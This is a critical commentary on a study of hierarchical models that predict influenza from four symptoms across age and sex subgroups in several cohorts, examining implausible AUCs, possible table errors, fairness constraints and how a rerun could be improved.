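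The very low AUCs deserve more attention than they get in the paper. Duplicated features had an AUC of 0.105 for men aged 16 to 44. Reversing the model's scores would have raised it to 0.895, compared with 0.787 for the hierarchy. For women aged 45 to 64, reversing the scores would have raised the AUC from 0.118 to 0.882, compared with 0.767 for the hierarchy. So the four symptoms carried a lot of information about these people, and the hierarchy captured only some of it.

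The very poor result for duplicated features is also odd, because the method had the same 183 FluWatch labels as the target-only model, which scored 0.808 for the same men. Perhaps the 6,755 source records outweighed those labels. A coding error, such as a reversed variable in one dataset, would have the same effect, and we can't tell from the published figures which happened. If the cause was a coding error, much of the hierarchy's advantage over duplicated features in FluWatch would disappear.

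### Four AUCs of exactly 0.500

In four subgroups, the hierarchy had the highest AUC with exactly 0.500. It came first only because every other method scored below 0.5.

| Subgroup | Target-only model | Duplicated features | Hierarchy with age and sex | Fewest pairs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoViral, men 65 and over | 0.238 | 0.112 | 0.500 | 40 |
| Hong Kong, girls under 5 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.500 | 16 |
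| Hutterite, men 65 and over | 0.286 | 0.405 | 0.500 | 21 |
| Hutterite, women 65 and over | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.500 | 25 |

An AUC of exactly 0.500 four times over suggests that the model gave everyone in these subgroups the same score. A likely reason is that the hierarchy's weights can't be negative, so where symptoms seem to point away from infection, the best fit sets them all to zero. (This assumes that the team fitted the weights separately for each subgroup, which the paper implies but doesn't state clearly.)

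The hierarchy's constant score is a safer failure than the other methods' backwards ranking, which would lead a clinic that trusted it to test the wrong people first. But a clinic can get a constant score without a model, so these four subgroups should not count as successes.

The last column of the table is an inference from the printed decimals, since the subgroup results come without numbers of cases and non-cases. Since a tied pair counts as half, AUC must be a whole number of half-pairs divided by twice the number of pairs, and ties are common with only 16 possible combinations of symptoms. For Hutterite men aged 65 and over, the three AUCs in the table are

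0.286 = 12 ÷ 42, 0.405 = 17 ÷ 42 and 0.500 = 21 ÷ 42.

Twenty-one pairs, with ties, would produce all three values, and no smaller number would. The pairs could come from three men of one class and seven of the other, or from one man of one class and 21 of the other. Larger numbers of pairs, such as 42 or 63, would also fit.

Other evidence makes a small number plausible. Nazia, Pullenayegum and Loeb (2026), in *Individual and Environmental Factors Influencing Influenza Transmission*, studied the same Hutterite colonies in the 2008–09 season. Only 160 of the 3,271 residents were 65 or over. The trial collected specimens only from people who became ill, and the risk of influenza fell by about 3% with each year of age.

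With three cases and seven non-cases, random scores give an AUC with a standard error of about 0.21. An AUC of 0.286 is only one standard error below 0.5, so it is weak evidence that the target-only model really ranked these men backwards. The evidence is stronger for the GoViral men. If their 40 pairs came from five men of one class and eight of the other, an AUC of 0.112 would be more than two standard errors below 0.5. But it is also one of the lowest of more than a hundred values, some of which would be extreme by chance.

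The results for girls under 5 in FluWatch show how misleading a large improvement can be. The target-only model scored 0.158, duplicated features 0.711 and the hierarchy 0.868. The smallest number of pairs, each with one girl from each class, that could produce all three scores is 19. Since 19 is prime, this would mean one girl in one class and 19 in the other. If so, the rise from 0.158 to 0.868 reflects only a change in how the models ranked one girl relative to the other 19.

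### The gaps that remain

In both the Hutterite and the Hong Kong data, the hierarchy's AUC ranges from 0.500 in one of the subgroups above to 1.000 in another, a gap of 0.5. The size of these gaps is very uncertain because the lowest AUCs may be based on ten or twenty people.

The gap between Hutterite men and women aged 16 to 44 is more worrying. The hierarchy scored 0.576 for the men and 1.000 for the women, a difference of 0.424. This is probably one of the better-filled age bands, since more than half of the colonies' residents were aged 16 to 64. The target-only model, pooled regression and duplicated features also scored below 0.5 for these men and at least 0.78 for these women, so the hierarchy improved ranking for both sexes but left most of the gap in place. Symptoms may be less informative for the men, or the men's symptoms may have been recorded differently. *Development and validation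 of clinical prediction models to distinguish influenza* (Vuichard-Gysin, Mertz and colleagues, 2019) reports that in this trial one family member, usually the mother, filled in the symptom diary for the whole household. Women may therefore have reported their own symptoms more fully than their husbands'. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would call for better data collection rather than a different model.

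### Results that need checking

The hierarchy reached an AUC of 1.000 in Hutterite girls aged 5 to 15, who belong to the largest age band in the dataset, and in women aged 16 to 44. That is surprisingly high for four symptoms. People in the same subgroup with the same symptoms must get the same score, so a perfect AUC requires that no infected person in the subgroup has the same combination of symptoms as an uninfected person.

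Vuichard-Gysin and colleagues predicted influenza from symptoms in the same trial, but their models performed far worse. They recorded at least nine symptoms, developed separate models for children and adults on about two-thirds of the data, and tested them on the rest.

| Group | Model | AUC in the validation data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Children up to 17 | Points score | 0.70 (0.63–0.77) |
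| Children up to 17 | Classification tree | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
| Adults | Points score | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) |
| Adults | Classification tree | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) |

Only about half of the children and about a fifth of the adults with influenza had a fever. The symptoms of infected and uninfected people overlap so much that it is hard to believe fever, cough, muscle pain and sore throat could perfectly separate the two groups in any subgroup of reasonable size.

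The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies probably used different outcomes. The 2020 paper describes its 787 positive Hutterite tests as influenza, but they probably include other respiratory viruses. Nazia and colleagues count only 239 confirmed influenza infections in the colonies in the 2008–09 season, and Vuichard-Gysin and colleagues count 321 over three seasons, including only each person's first respiratory illness of the season. A label broader than influenza would also matter for the transfer between datasets, since a model can't learn the signs of influenza from patients with colds. It wouldn't obviously make perfect separation easier, because colds also cause coughs and sore throats.

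Another problem is that pooled regression and duplicated features have identical AUCs in all ten Hutterite subgroups in the published table, but their overall AUCs are 0.724 and 0.732. Neither method uses age or sex, so each scores people only on their symptoms. If both methods rank the symptom combinations in the same order, their overall AUCs should match too. If the rankings differ, ten identical subgroup AUCs would be very unlikely. Someone may have copied one row over the other. In an earlier draft of the paper, only five of the ten values match.

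The draft also differs from the published table in other places. It gives the hierarchy an AUC of 0.657 for FluWatch women aged 16 to 44, below the target-only model's 0.808 and outside the published range of 0.747 to 0.928. It also gives pooled regression 0.656 for Hong Kong girls under 5, which would have beaten the hierarchy's 0.500. The changes may be corrections, but they are still a reason to want the code and raw counts before relying on any single subgroup.

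### The case for leaving out a fairness constraint

Mhasawade and colleagues aim to reduce error in each subgroup. They don't impose a *fairness constraint*, which is a condition added to training that forces a model to perform about equally well in every group. They expect the resulting classifier to differ between subgroups because the relationship between symptoms and infection varies among them. Where the classifier performs badly in a subgroup, they propose collecting more data. They suggest that public-health teams can compare the subgroup's local parameters with the shared ones to identify which groups to sample further.

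The premise that symptoms mean different things at different ages holds up well. In the Hutterite trial, Vuichard-Gysin and colleagues found that fever helped predict influenza in children but not in adults. The useful signs in adults were chills, cough and muscle pain. A rule that uses the same symptoms for both groups would lose this information.

There are also practical reasons not to constrain the model to perform equally well in every subgroup. The easiest way to equalise AUC across the Hutterite subgroups would be to lower them all to 0.500. A constraint also needs labelled data from every subgroup. If the Hutterite test data included only ten men aged 65 and over, the training data would have included two or three, and forcing the model to perform equally well for them would mean fitting it to their individual peculiarities.

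The paper's proposed alternative is weaker than the argument against constraints. For each subgroup, the paper marks whether the model relied on local or shared parameters, but this is a poor guide to which groups need help. Of the four subgroups with an AUC of 0.500, two relied on local parameters and two on shared ones. The model also relied on local parameters for FluWatch girls aged 5 to 15, whose AUC was 0.928, and Hutterite girls under 5 (0.902). A health department that sampled more people wherever the model relied on local parameters would spend money on groups with good results and overlook older people in the Hutterite colonies. Counting the cases in each subgroup would be simpler and more useful.

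A team could also protect subgroups without forcing equality between them, by leaving training unconstrained and using the model only in subgroups where it has clearly performed above 0.5. People in the four subgroups with constant scores would then be tested as they were before, and the model's good results elsewhere would be unaffected.

### What a rerun should add

The study gives reasonable evidence that sharing information by age and sex can improve ranking when target labels are limited. The hierarchy beat the target-only model in most subgroups and on every dataset. It is less clear whether the hierarchy itself caused the improvement, because duplicated features with age and sex did nearly as well in 2018 but were the worst method in 2020. The study does not show that the hierarchy closes gaps between age and sex groups. It also shows no useful ranking for men aged 65 and over in GoViral,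 or for either sex of that age in the Hutterite colonies.

The number of cases and non-cases behind each subgroup AUC would be the most valuable addition and the easiest to make. With those counts, readers could calculate rough confidence intervals themselves instead of guessing the number of pairs from the AUC's third decimal place. The overall AUC should come from all pairs of cases and non-cases, and the plain average of the subgroup AUCs should be reported separately under its own name.

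A rerun should also repeat the comparison over many random draws of labels, with label shares of 10%, 15% and 25% as well as 20%, so that the result doesn't depend on one draw or one share. If the Hutterite data include only a dozen men aged 65 and over, more draws won't help, and the rerun should combine these men with women of that age or with men aged 45 to 64.

In Hong Kong, health workers swabbed people who lived together. Swabs from one household resemble each other, so the bootstrap used to compute the intervals should resample whole households. Each household should also fall entirely within either the training data or the test data.

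The outcome should be influenza alone wherever the records allow it. The Hutterite trial's records allow this because the trial tested specifically for influenza A and B. A second analysis with any respiratory virus as the outcome would show how much the broader label contributed to the original results.

Finally, the rerun should include the source model without adaptation and, for each subgroup, the difference between the hierarchy with and without age and sex. In the Hutterite data that difference is 0.134 overall, but it is not yet known how much of the gain occurred among men aged 16 to 44, the group with the most room for improvement.
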